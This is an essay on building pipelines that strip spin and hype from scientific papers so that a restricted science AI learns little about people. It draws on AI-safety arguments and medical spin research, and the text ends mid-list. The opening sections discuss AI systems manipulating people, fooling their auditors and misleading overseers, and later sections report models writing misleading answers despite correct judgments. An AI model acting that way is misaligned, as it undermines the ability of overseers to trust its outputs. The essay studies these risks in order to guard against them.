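# Stripping rhetoric from scientific papers with general language models, and what it means for scientific AI built without models of people

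## What is a rhetoric-stripping pipeline, and why would anyone want one?

A rhetoric-stripping pipeline is a proposed way of preparing scientific papers as training text for an AI. Rhetoric here means the features of a paper that serve to persuade its reader, beyond reporting what the researchers did and found. One system, the filter model, rewrites the papers without these features. A second system, the restricted model, is trained only on the rewritten versions. For safety, the restricted model should have extensive knowledge of chemistry or medicine but very little knowledge of people, which would leave it poorly equipped to deceive or manipulate them.

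A general language model is the obvious choice of filter because it already represents how persuasion works. The choice is awkward because the restricted model is supposed to be a system that doesn't represent this.

### Some terms from machine learning

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the opening of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. The program is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength called its weight. During training, the network predicts the tokens in an enormous body of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the right token would have scored higher. The network learns the features it uses through this training, as the *International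 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Engineers do not write grammar or chemistry into it.

A language model's weights can therefore encode anything that makes the next token easier to predict, and for text written by people, that includes a lot of knowledge about people. For example, the next line of a tenant's letter to a landlord depends on what the tenant wants. A human model is whatever inside an AI lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. Some researchers build human models on purpose. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes networks that learn from individual responses in published psychology experiments and predict what people will choose in such tasks. A general language model acquires a much broader human model as a by-product of learning to predict text.

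Pre-training is the first long stage of training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material to suit the model to a task. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the rest. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The pipeline resembles distillation because the restricted model learns from text that the filter model wrote.

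A classifier labels its input and does not write any text. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) used one to sort about 136,000 abstracts into 20 fields of study in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*. Its precision (the share of its labels that were right) was 0.87, and its recall (the share of true cases that it found) was 0.82. To measure promotional language, they used a cruder method, a list of 139 words such as "unprecedented" and "alarming". A word list cannot distinguish "stellar" meaning "excellent" from "stellar" meaning "of stars", so they had to check that such double meanings were not distorting their findings.

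### The case against human models

In 2019 Ramana Kumar, of the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. Nearly all practical work on AI safety at the time relied on systems that learn what people want or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant called for more work on powerful systems that don't use human models, and gave four reasons to be cautious about using such models.

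The essay's main concern is the independent audit. Suppose an AI designs a transit system and people inspect the plan before anyone builds it. If the AI knows about transport but not about its inspectors, a plan that looks good probably is good, because the AI had no other way to make it look good. If the AI also has an accurate model of what inspectors approve of, the plan may look good merely because it suits them, and the inspectors cannot tell which is the case. The essay compares a student who studies the subject with one who studies past exam papers, whose mark is weaker evidence of what they know. Leaving out human models reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because engineers who reject bad designs and debug the system until one passes are also selecting for designs that pass. That pressure is weaker, since it acts only between rounds of debugging and not throughout the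 AI's own search.

Then there are bugs. A system may not come out quite as its designers intended, and Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that its errors had nothing to do with human preferences. They distinguish three dangers:

- **Wrongly encoded values.** In the extreme case a programmer puts a minus sign where a plus sign belongs. A system that pursues the reverse of what people want is far worse than one that obsessively solves puzzles.
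- **Manipulation.** Hiding activity, getting round security and misleading the people in charge are all easier with a good psychological model of those people. Human modelling, they write, "is very close to human manipulation in design space".
- **Threats.** If a system accurately encodes human values and acts to satisfy them, an outsider can gain by threatening those values.

The last two reasons depend on the possibility that a detailed model of a person is something like a person. "Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of computations that matter morally, for instance because they can suffer. A system that models humans seems more likely to contain such computations. It might also produce unexpected agents, because people pursue goals and a network that learns to predict them may develop an internal part that pursues goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant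 think human modelling raises this risk only slightly.

For an AI that only does science, the audit and manipulation arguments seem the most important. Threats matter only if the system holds human values, which a restricted model would not, and the mind crime argument depends on unsettled questions about which computations can suffer.

### Proposals for an AI confined to science

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described such a system, which he called "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then check that it was considering nothing else by using transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a network computes. Hubinger argued that without complex models of human behaviour, the system would be much less able to trick anyone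 but might still cure diseases or design new materials.

He also saw serious gaps. A model that considers only the problems it is given could still create another model without that limit. And a STEM AI could not help make other AI systems safe, because its own safety comes from not thinking about people. It might give people the technology to build more advanced AI without matching progress in controlling it.

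Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, has an entry on a closely related idea, the "behaviorist genie", an AI that understands matter and technology but may model minds only in approved, limited ways. One version would enforce this limit on itself, which is demanding because it would need to reliably detect every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model things that people had partly affected. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented under the entry that the idea was so unlikely to become relevant that more urgent problems should be considered first.

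A rhetoric-stripping pipeline applies the restriction earlier, in the training text, so that there would be less to police. This relies on models not learning what their text leaves out, and the evidence for that is good for at least one kind of knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological hazards from the pre-training text of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not acquire the knowledge, and an adversary could not easily bring it out by fine-tuning them later. A filter can delete documents about a topic such as biohazards, but persuasion occurs in papers on every topic, often in the same sentence as the result, so removing it requires rewriting the text.

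### Why papers are a problem

Hubinger's STEM AI learns from problems, which might be nearly all a theorem prover needs. But a system that judges which drug works or which alloy cracks needs measurements, and most of those are in papers. Training on papers is already routine. Gupta (2026), working alone with two graphics processors, trained a 1.36-billion-parameter model on the raw source files of papers in mathematics, computer science and physics.

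Scientists also write papers to win over editors, reviewers and readers. Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024), in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, found at least one "hype" adjective in 67.0% of abstracts from 1985 and 92.5% of those from 2020. Stavrova and colleagues found that about two extra promotional words in an abstract were associated with 9% to 14% more citations a year, though this correlation cannot show that the words caused the extra citations.

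Loaded words are easier to remove than spin, which is medical researchers' term for reporting that makes results look better than the data support, whether by intent or carelessness. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin. Among those that measured it in the abstracts of clinical trials, the share of abstracts with spin ranged from about 10% to 84%, with a median of 57%. That median is probably higher than the rate for trials in general, because many of the reports looked only at trials whose main result was not statistically significant, where the temptation to use spin is greatest.

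Spin and hype could harm a restricted model in two ways. The model might learn bad science, such as that a drug works when the trial did not show that it does. It might also learn about people, because a paper's persuasive moves are evidence of what persuades scientists. A network predicts the next sentence of a discussion section better if it represents what a reviewer would like to hear. Similarly, Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment was much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on text and video made by people.

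### The three stages, with an example

A paper on a hypothetical trial with 100 patients in each group might include the sentence "Strikingly, the drug cut relapses from 24% to 18%, a promising trend (p = 0.30)." The p-value means that if the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 30% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

The pipeline first detects the spin. A detector should flag "strikingly" and "promising trend", as well as "cut", which implies that the drug caused a difference that could easily be due to chance.

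Next it neutralises the passage by removing the slant and keeping the facts: "Relapse occurred in 18% of patients on the drug and 24% of patients on placebo; the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30)." The mention of placebo had to come from elsewhere in the paper, and without it the original wording could be read as a fall over time in a single group.

Finally it writes the finding into a template with fixed fields. The result is a structured claim:

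| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intervention | The drug |
| Comparator | Placebo |
| Outcome | Relapse |
| Estimate | 6 percentage points fewer relapses |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval from 17 points fewer to 5 points more |

Those fields leave little room for rhetoric, but some can survive in the choice of what to enter. If the trial had been designed to measure survival and found no benefit, and the paper had then emphasized relapses, every entry in the table would be accurate and the record would still mislead. This is framing, the choice of what to stress, compare with or leave out, and nobody can detect it from the one sentence.

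### What exists so far

Nobody appears to have built all three stages to keep models of people out of a scientific AI, or to have tested whether an AI trained that way has weaker models of people. The evidence comes from work on the individual stages, most of it done for other reasons.

Some of that work only looks similar. Rose, Herrmann and Erhardt (2025), in *Cleaning English Abstracts of Scientific Publications*, present a language model that removes copyright notices and similar clutter from abstracts but leaves the argument alone. *SciGPT* (2025), which describes a scientific language model, used GPT-4 to screen out unscientific and toxic text but included 490,000 items of general dialogue in the fine-tuning data, so it plainly wasn't trying to keep people out of the data. For the detection stage, *Hype or not?* (2025) treats the automatic detection of promotional language in biomedical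 papers as a task in its own right. The template stage is further along. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), language models now extract structured records from papers remarkably well, but still have trouble when a paper relies on complex tables, figures or unstated conditions.

The work closest to the whole pipeline was motivated by copyright law, which protects an author's expression but not the facts. *Project Alexandria* (Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues, 2025) used language models to convert papers, paragraph by paragraph, into "Knowledge Units", which record entities, attributes and relationships without the original wording. It measured how much information survived with multiple-choice questions about the source texts. On physics abstracts, one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, answered 95% correctly with the original text, 93% with only the Knowledge Units and 34% with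 neither. The gap was larger on full physics papers, with 84% correct using the units and 91% using the originals.

Those are good results for preserving facts, but they don't measure slant, since a record that kept every fact and all the spin would have scored just as well. Schuhmann and colleagues also did not train a model on the units. Their own worked example shows how slant can survive. The source paragraph promotes an unorthodox theory of the Moon's orbit and asserts that the Earth-Moon system agrees with the theory "very well". The Knowledge Unit drops "very well" but keeps the agreement as a plain relation between the two, so the authors' verdict on their own theory now looks like a fact. One remedy would be to keep such claims and record who made them, which LawZero's *The Scientist AI* calls contextualisation.

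### The dependence claim

The dependence claim is that removing rhetoric well requires a capable general model that already represents authors' intentions. The argument has the following steps.

1. The rhetoric of a paper lies partly in its words and partly in its authors' choices about what to stress, compare with or leave out.
2. The same words and choices can also be innocent, so a filter cannot work from a list of forbidden ones.
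3. To tell the persuasive uses from the innocent ones, a filter must represent what the authors were trying to make the reader believe.
4. A filter that represents this has a human model.
5. Only a capable general language model has a human model good enough for the job, across all the fields in which scientists write.
6. So a filter that removes rhetoric well must be a capable general language model, human model included.

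Steps 3 and 5 look the most open to challenge. Careless authors produce spin without trying to, and a program that compares a paper's conclusions with its results may never need information about motives. A small classifier might also be good enough within one field.

If the claim is true, it conflicts with a condition in Kumar and Garrabrant's essay. They wanted useful tasks turned into well-specified tasks that do not depend on humans, "either solely by humans or by systems that do not model humans". They were writing about tasks, not training text, but the same reasoning applies because a filter model decides every sentence that the restricted model will learn from. A general language model fails the condition both because its pre-training text came from people and because developers commonly tune it to produce what people prefer. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is a system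 that predicts whether people will approve of an outcome.

People could meet the condition by cleaning the papers themselves if the selection were small enough. Gupta's modest model was trained on 52 billion tokens. If half of those were distinct words of prose, and an editor could clean a thousand words an hour, the job would take 13,000 editors one year. The other permitted option is a filter that does not model humans, but by steps 3 and 4 such a filter could not do the job well.

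## Must the filter understand what an author is trying to do?

People often correct a misleading sentence without knowing why anyone wrote it. This casts doubt on the third step, which the dependence claim relies on. That step holds that a filter can tell persuasion from plain reporting only if it represents what the authors wanted readers to believe. How far a filter could correct sentences without representing this depends on the kind of rhetoric, and the abstract of one breast cancer trial contains several kinds.

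### One abstract and its neutral version

In *Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole*, Osborne, Pippen and colleagues (2002) compared fulvestrant, a new hormone treatment, with anastrozole, an established one. Their 400 patients were postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment. The main outcome was time to progression, the time until the cancer grew or the patient died.

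The hazard ratio was 0.92, so patients on fulvestrant progressed at a rate 8% lower than patients on anastrozole. The confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from 26% lower to 14% higher. The p-value was 0.43. Osborne and colleagues nonetheless concluded that fulvestrant was "at least as effective as anastrozole, with efficacy end points slightly favoring fulvestrant".

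Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, rewrote cancer trial abstracts without spin to find out whether spin affects clinicians. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, reprinted this abstract in both versions, which differ as follows (fulvestrant's figure comes first):

| | Original | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
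| Main result | "as effective as" | "not more effective than" |
| Time to treatment failure | Absent | 4.6 and 3.3 months; hazard ratio 0.96 (0.77 to 1.19) |
| Deaths so far | Absent | 35.4% and 33.5% |
| Clinical benefit | 42.2% and 36.1% (p = 0.26) | Absent |
| Median duration of response, responders only | 19.0 and 10.8 months | Absent |
| Closing remark | "an additional treatment option" | Absent |

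Treatment failure includes stopping the drug for any reason, and clinical benefit means the tumour shrank or stayed stable for at least 24 weeks. Both versions report that 17.5% of patients in each group responded to treatment, and that average response duration, counting all patients, was 1.35 times as long with fulvestrant, a statistically significant difference.

### Promotional words and overreaching conclusions

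Promotional words take the least understanding to remove. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention*, a study of health news, defines linguistic spin as any word or expression that emphasises a treatment's benefit, and no list could cover all of those. But the surrounding sentence usually shows whether a word like "strikingly" adds information, and a filter can delete one that doesn't, whatever the author's reasons for writing it. A word list plus a small classifier that uses each word's context would probably be enough. Neither would help much with the breast cancer abstract, which has hardly any hype. Its most slanted adverb is "slightly", which usually tones a claim down.

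The filter needs statistical rules to catch conclusions that the data don't support. To support "at least as effective", an interval must exclude the possibility that the new drug is worse, or at least worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. The interval here reaches 1.14 and the abstract mentions no margin, so the filter must remove the phrase. It must also remove "slightly favoring", at least for the main outcome. The filter needs enough command of language to recognise a claim of equivalence, but it doesn't need to work out why Osborne and colleagues made it. *Moderate to high levels of spin in studies*, a review of research on shoulder surgery, lists this error, claiming equivalence from non-significant results with wide intervals, as a type of spin.

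The interval also fails to support the neutral version's claim, "not more effective", because it extends down to 0.74. According to a report on fulvestrant by EMA (2005), the European Union's medicines regulator, the trial's planners had recruited enough patients to detect a hazard ratio of 0.70 or lower, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller advantage. The human editors therefore replaced one overstatement with a milder one in the opposite direction. The interval alone justifies only a sentence such as "The trial did not establish a difference in time to progression", followed by the figures.

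### What the trial set out to show

The right wording also depends on the trial's purpose. A superiority trial tests whether a new treatment is better than the old one, while a non-inferiority trial tests whether it is worse by more than a set margin. EMA reports that the fulvestrant trial began as a superiority trial, and that the company switched to claiming non-inferiority after the results did not show superiority.

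The company then asked independent experts, who did not know the results, to propose a margin. They estimated that the disease would take about 5 months to progress with anastrozole and, more speculatively, about 3 months with no treatment. A new drug should keep at least half of that two-month benefit, so the data had to rule out a median below 4 months. Dividing 5 by 4 gave a maximum acceptable hazard ratio of 1.25, and the trial's upper limit of 1.14 is well below that.

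The EMA accepted this reasoning. It also judged that this trial and a similar European one together passed a stricter test. On the report's rounded figures, however, they narrowly fail it, because the upper limit was 1.10 and the margin works out at about 1.09.

If the planners had written the 1.25 margin into the protocol at the start, "no more than 25% worse" would have been a legitimate finding from the same data. A filter therefore cannot choose the neutral wording from the interval alone. The original abstract does not help, because it mentions neither the first aim nor the switch. *Fulvestrant versus anastrozole for the treatment of advanced breast carcinoma* (Robertson, Osborne and colleagues, 2003) pooled the two trials and disclosed both, but still concluded that fulvestrant was "at least as effective". *Fulvestrant is an effective and well-tolerated endocrine therapy for postmenopausal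 women* (Vergote and Robertson, 2004) repeated that phrase, then changed it to "equal efficacy" in the closing sentence.

A trial's aim is something its planners intended, but they wrote it down, so a filter can look it up instead of inferring it from their prose. The correction doesn't depend on why Osborne and colleagues chose their phrase, whether they wanted to help the drug or sincerely thought the later analysis justified the wording.

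### Switched and omitted outcomes

The neutral version contains results missing from the original abstract, so the editor needed the full paper to write it. A list of what the trial had planned to measure would have shown the editor where to look. EMA lists the planned secondary outcomes as response rate, duration of response, time to treatment failure, time to death, symptoms, quality of life, tolerability and drug levels in the body.

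Much of the rewriting comes from comparing the abstract with this list. The abstract omits time to treatment failure and deaths, which are on the list, and adds clinical benefit, which is not. A program could find all three discrepancies without knowing which results made the drug look good.

A general statistical rule explains another deletion. The figures of 19.0 and 10.8 months cover only patients who responded, roughly 36 on fulvestrant and 34 on anastrozole. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but the responders in each group may not be. The ratio of 1.35 is based on all the patients, so it could stay.

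The list alone does not determine which missing outcomes to add. The editors added deaths and treatment failure but left out symptoms and quality of life. Each neutral abstract had to be within 25 words of the original's length, so they had to judge what a clinician reading it would most want to know.

For newer trials, a filter would normally get the list from the trial registration, a public record of planned outcomes that researchers file in advance. This trial began recruiting in 1997, before the main American registry opened, so a filter would need the protocol or the regulator's report instead.

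Matching outcomes between the plan and the paper takes some knowledge of the subject. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) treated this matching as a separate task. In its data, a planned outcome of "log HbA1c" matches a reported outcome of "glycaemic control", because HbA1c is a measure of blood sugar. "Blood pressure" and "systolic BP" do not match, because systolic pressure is only one of the two blood pressure readings. A filter with no medical knowledge would get both wrong, and knowing what the authors hoped to achieve would not help.

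### Framing by emphasis and comparison

Framing is harder because every part of a misleading passage may be accurate. Both versions of the breast cancer abstract report median times to progression of 5.4 months with fulvestrant and 3.4 months with anastrozole. EMA noted that the two groups' progression curves were similar overall and that the gap at the median did not last. In the European trial, the medians were 5.5 and 5.1 months. From the abstract alone, a reader could easily conclude that fulvestrant typically delays progression by two months.

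No word list would flag these medians, and they describe the main planned outcome. A statistical rule could require the whole curve beside them. But to recognize that the two medians are misleading without the curve, a filter has to predict how readers will interpret them. Modeling the authors adds little here, because researchers routinely report medians.

Comparisons across trials can mislead in the same way. In their abstract, Vergote and Robertson described fulvestrant as non-inferior to anastrozole on overall survival, with medians of 26.4 and 24.2 months. Those figures come from the European trial alone. EMA later reported that in the North American trial, median survival was longer on anastrozole, at 911 days compared with 844 on fulvestrant. Neither difference was statistically significant. Vergote and Robertson may not have had the North American figures yet, so the omission may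 have been innocent. Either way, naming the trial that produced the numbers fixes the problem.

### The case for intention

The best case for an author model comes from the philosophy of language. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, argued that people mean something by an utterance when they intend it to affect an audience by getting the audience to recognize that intention. In his example, a photograph of a man's wife being unduly familiar with someone will make the man suspicious even if he comes across it by accident, but a drawing of the same scene will do so only if he thinks the person who drew it was trying to tell him something.

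As with the drawing, readers of prose have to work out what the author is telling them. When Osborne and colleagues call fulvestrant "an additional treatment option", they are not reporting a measurement, and many readers will take the phrase as a recommendation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* gives the example "He has not been convicted of a crime yet". This means only that no conviction has happened so far, but many listeners would infer that the man is a criminal and will probably be convicted. A filter that checked only literal meanings would let such sentences through.

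But Grice's theory isn't enough to support the dependence claim. For Grice, only the speaker's primary intention bears on meaning, not what the speaker hopes the audience will do with the information. To interpret "at least as effective", a filter has to identify which claim the authors are making, but not whether they wanted citations, sales or better care for patients.

Hidden slant may not count as meaning in Grice's sense. He imagined someone leaving another man's handkerchief at a murder scene to make a detective think that man was the murderer. The handkerchief does not "mean" that its owner is the murderer, because whoever left it doesn't want the detective to notice the intention behind it. Deliberate selective reporting is similar, since it works best when readers don't notice it. The detective could discover the deception by thinking about who might have planted the handkerchief,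 but could also check where its owner was that night. Comparing a paper with its protocol is like checking the owner's whereabouts.

A second argument for intention comes from marketing research. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, a theory of how people cope with attempts to influence them. In this model, people draw on what they know about the topic, the persuader and the tactics persuaders use. When they recognise a tactic, they interpret the message differently, as when a compliment from a salesman starts to sound like part of the pitch.

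This kind of knowledge would help a filter decide where to look. If a trial's main result is disappointing, for example, the filter might examine the secondary outcomes more closely. Motive is a poor guide to what to delete, though. The significant result on response duration favours fulvestrant, as a partisan author would wish, but it was a planned outcome, and the editors kept it. A filter that removed whatever served the authors' interests would have deleted this real finding.

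The dependence claim therefore uses "what the authors were trying to make the reader believe" in two senses. Step 3 is true in the weak sense, because any system that understands a paper must represent what its authors assert. Step 5, which calls for a large general model, relies on a stronger sense that includes a much fuller picture of the authors' motives and tactics. Most of the edits to the breast cancer abstract did not require such a picture.

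### Spin without a motive

Medical researchers have mostly kept motive out of their definition of spin. Boutron and colleagues did describe it as reporting "to convince readers", which sounds deliberate. But Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, in *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses was developed*, counted slanted reporting as spin whether it was "intentional or not". They sorted 39 types into three groups:

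- **Misleading reporting** leaves out or distorts information about the methods or results, for instance by reporting only favourable outcomes.
- **Misleading interpretation** draws a conclusion that the results do not support, such as a claim of safety based on a non-significant difference in harms with a wide interval.
- **Inappropriate extrapolation** stretches a result to other patients, treatments or outcomes.

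Yavchitz and colleagues worked on reviews that combine many studies, but *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* uses the same three groups for single studies.

Even neutral wording can lead to extrapolation. Osborne and colleagues tested 250 mg of fulvestrant a month in women who had already had hormone treatment. A later superiority trial, FALCON, compared 500 mg with anastrozole in 462 women who had not. Pharmacy Times, in *FDA Greenlights Fulvestrant Monotherapy for Expanded Use in Advanced Breast Cancer*, reported that the women on fulvestrant went significantly longer without progression. A restricted model that learned only "fulvestrant is not more effective than anastrozole" would have learned something misleading. Template fields for dose and population would prevent this without referring to the authors' aims.

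Yavchitz and colleagues listed four possible causes of spin: ignorance of scientific standards, imitation of earlier papers, unconscious prejudice and deliberate attempts to influence readers. They also called for research into why authors use it. So they could classify spin in detail before anyone knew what caused it.

This counts against the need for an author model but does not rule it out, because people can rely on their sense of an author's motive even when applying a definition that omits motive. Yavchitz and colleagues called the identification of spin subjective, and the people who do it draw on a lifetime's knowledge of other people.

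### A model of readers instead

A defender of the dependence claim could make the weaker claim that a filter needs to predict what readers will infer, whatever the authors intended. The medical literature gives this some support. Yavchitz and colleagues measured the severity of spin by how likely it is to distort readers' interpretation. The 122 specialists they surveyed ranked unsupported recommendations for clinical practice as most severe, followed by misleading titles and selective reporting.

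Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract either with spin or without it. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial but the trial 0.59 points less rigorous. A filter could not predict that combination from statistics alone and would need a model of how clinicians read.

A model of readers is just as much a human model as a model of authors, since it predicts what people will believe. It may be worse for safety. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a system being audited might know what its inspectors find convincing, and inspectors are readers. Knowing which true sentences will mislead a clinician is much more useful for manipulation than knowing that a researcher wanted a promotion.

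The pipeline might avoid much of this by not writing for human readers. The editors of the breast cancer abstract had to guess what clinicians wanted because space was short. A restricted model could take in every planned outcome with its estimate and interval, along with the dose, the population, the original aim and the fact that the margin came later. The filter would not need to write a conclusion or pick out the most interesting results. People would still have to judge what matters when choosing the template's fields, but they would do this once for many papers, and others could inspect their choices.

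This works best where researchers record their plans in advance, as they do for many clinical trials. A chemist who reports a catalyst's performance at one temperature has seldom listed beforehand the temperatures to be tested. That temperature might be standard in the field, or it might be the only one at which the catalyst worked well. Without a plan, a filter would have to judge from the paper itself, and its best evidence could be a guess about what the chemist was trying to do.

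## How general and capable must a spin detector be?

Step 5 of the dependence claim is that only a capable general language model understands people well enough to clean papers in every field. Capability and generality are different requirements. A small program trained on cancer trials might detect spin very well there and be useless on a paper about catalysts. Most of the evidence comes from medical abstracts and from models released in 2023 and 2024, which are much weaker than current ones.

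### Judging whole abstracts

Yun and colleagues ran the broadest test, giving 22 language models the 60 abstracts from Boutron and colleagues' experiment, 30 with spin and 30 neutral versions. None of the trials had found a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome. The abstracts referred only to "treatment A" and "comparator B", so a drug's reputation could not influence the answer. In the prompt, the researchers described spin in one sentence, giving emphasis on a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients as examples, and asked whether the abstract contained any.

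The models classified 67% of the abstracts correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The seven proprietary models averaged 75%, the eight open general models 64% and the seven biomedical models 63%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 58 of the 60 abstracts correct (97%), followed by GPT-4o Mini with 85%. Some of the weakest models gave the same answer for every abstract.

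Extra training on medical text gave no visible advantage. Larger models didn't always score higher either, since GPT-4o Mini outscored GPT-4o. But with only 60 abstracts, a score of 0.85 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its categories, then had it score 60 abstracts from the same experiment four times each. It was right in 230 of 240 cases, catching every abstract with spin and wrongly flagging about 9% of the neutral ones. With this fuller prompt, an older model nearly matched the best result from Yun and colleagues. They did not test GPT-4 Turbo, so we can't tell how much the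 list of categories helped.

Perlis then ran the detector on 663 abstracts from leading psychiatry journals, and it flagged 44.6% of them. If its error rates were the same as before, about 39% of the abstracts actually contained spin.

These scores might be too high if the models saw the public abstracts during training. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) hints at the size of this effect. It gave three newer models only the reference codes of 250 articles on cancer trials and asked whether each trial had met its main goal. The models were right 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering yes. The advantage is small, but a model might recognise a familiar abstract more easily than a reference code.

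The test may also be easier than it looks. Both of the neutral abstracts that Yun and colleagues print use the words "was not more effective than" in their conclusions. If Boutron's editors used that phrase often, a simple text search for it might score well. Yun and colleagues compared the models only with random guessing, so a high score does not show that the task needs a capable model.

They also tested the models on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. People had found spin in these abstracts, but GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. Average accuracy fell to 0.60, and the best model, this time GPT-4o Mini, reached 0.77. The new abstracts may have been harder, or GPT-4o may have left some spin in its neutral versions, in which case a model that correctly detected it would have been marked wrong.

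### Models that detect spin can still pass it on

A filter has to do more than detect whether an abstract has spin. Yun and colleagues asked the same models to rate each trial from 0 to 10 on five questions, including whether the treatment would benefit patients. On that question, the models' ratings were 3.38 points higher on average when the abstract had spin. The gap for Boutron's human experts was 0.71. All 22 models had a larger gap than the experts, including the six that had detected spin with more than 80% accuracy.

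The comparison with people is rough. A model that often gives ratings of 2 or 8 will show a larger gap than a cautious clinician who gives 4 or 6, even if both draw the same conclusion. The two versions of an abstract also report partly different results, so some difference in the ratings may be justified.

Yun and colleagues then tried three remedies: giving the model the correct label for whether the abstract contained spin, giving it its own earlier answer to that question, and asking it to detect spin and rate the trial in a single reply. The table shows the remaining gap on the question about benefit.

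| Prompt | Neutral versions by people | Neutral versions by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Detect and rate in one reply | 1.14 | Some reduction |

All three remedies also included an instruction to be more sceptical of abstracts with spin, so part of the improvement may come from the model marking down anything labelled as spin, without interpreting the results more accurately.

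One trial tested an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The version with spin highlighted women with mildly abnormal test results, whose detection rate rose from 11.4% to 14.4% with the addition. The neutral version gave the rates for all the women, which did not differ significantly (21.8% with the addition and 19.9% without). GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 from the version with spin and 3 from the neutral one. The gap grew when the prompt included the model's own spin label (7 and 2), but shrank when the model detected spin and rated the trial in one reply (4 and 2).

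If a pipeline only labeled a paper "contains spin" before a general model rewrote it, much of the slant would probably remain. Yun and colleagues found evidence of this when they asked the 22 models to explain each abstract to a ten-year-old, then had three models rate the treatments from these summaries alone. Ratings for the spun and unspun versions differed by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B, about as much as when models read the abstracts themselves.

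The gap depended much more on which model rated the summary than on which model wrote it. Only models rated the summaries, so the exact numbers reflect those models' weaknesses. But the raters would have had little to react to if the summaries had removed the spin.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

No published test of spin detection appears to cover the leading models of late 2025 or 2026. Windisch tested a related skill on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. Given the title and abstract of each of the 250 trials, the models were right 96% to 97% of the time about whether the trial had met its main goal. When Windisch reversed the reported result in each abstract, the models' answers matched the altered text in 96% to 99% of cases. These models can find and report a trial's main result.

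But Windisch changed the results and conclusions together, so they still agreed. Spin is often a conclusion that doesn't match the results, and this test did not measure how the models handle such a mismatch.

A different kind of experiment suggests that greater capability may not fix the problem by itself. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers that appeared after the models were trained. When Zyskind asked for a yes or no on whether anyone had already studied each question, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no for 98% of them. In its ordinary answers to a researcher, it said so plainly for only 8%. It usually granted that the question was open but described related papers as having already done most of the research.

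All six current systems that Zyskind tested had this gap. In a wider comparison of 22 models on the same papers, more capable models judged more accurately but had larger gaps between judgment and answer (the correlation between capability and gap was 0.81).

Zyskind's results show that a model can make the right judgment when asked and then write something misleading, as Yun and colleagues saw in older models. But overstating earlier work is different from repeating a trial's spin, and the results don't show that current models still repeat spin.

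Zyskind's remedies are useful for designing a filter. When all the systems had the same papers to read, 52% of their ordinary answers stated clearly that the question was open. Telling the models to give their judgment first raised this only to 63%, because the later sentences still exaggerated what other papers had done. Having a program insert the models' separate judgments into a fixed template raised it to 92%. A pipeline that stores each judgment in a structured claim might get a similar benefit, since the model would have less prose to slant.

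### Splitting detection into smaller checks

Before researchers began asking general models about spin, Koroleva, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *DeSpin*, built a prototype detector from much smaller parts. They argued that spin is too complex for a single yes-or-no question and that a detector should check for each type separately. DeSpin looks for three:

- **Switched outcomes.** The program finds the trial's registration number in the paper and downloads the registry entry. It then compares the planned main outcome with the outcomes in the abstract. It also checks whether the main outcome comes first or is tucked into a clause beginning with "although".
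- **Unsupported claims of equivalence.** The program looks for statements that two treatments are similar. It flags them unless the text also shows that the trial was designed to test equivalence or non-inferiority.
- **Comparisons within one group.** A sentence such as "both groups improved" can make a treatment sound effective even if patients did equally well without it.

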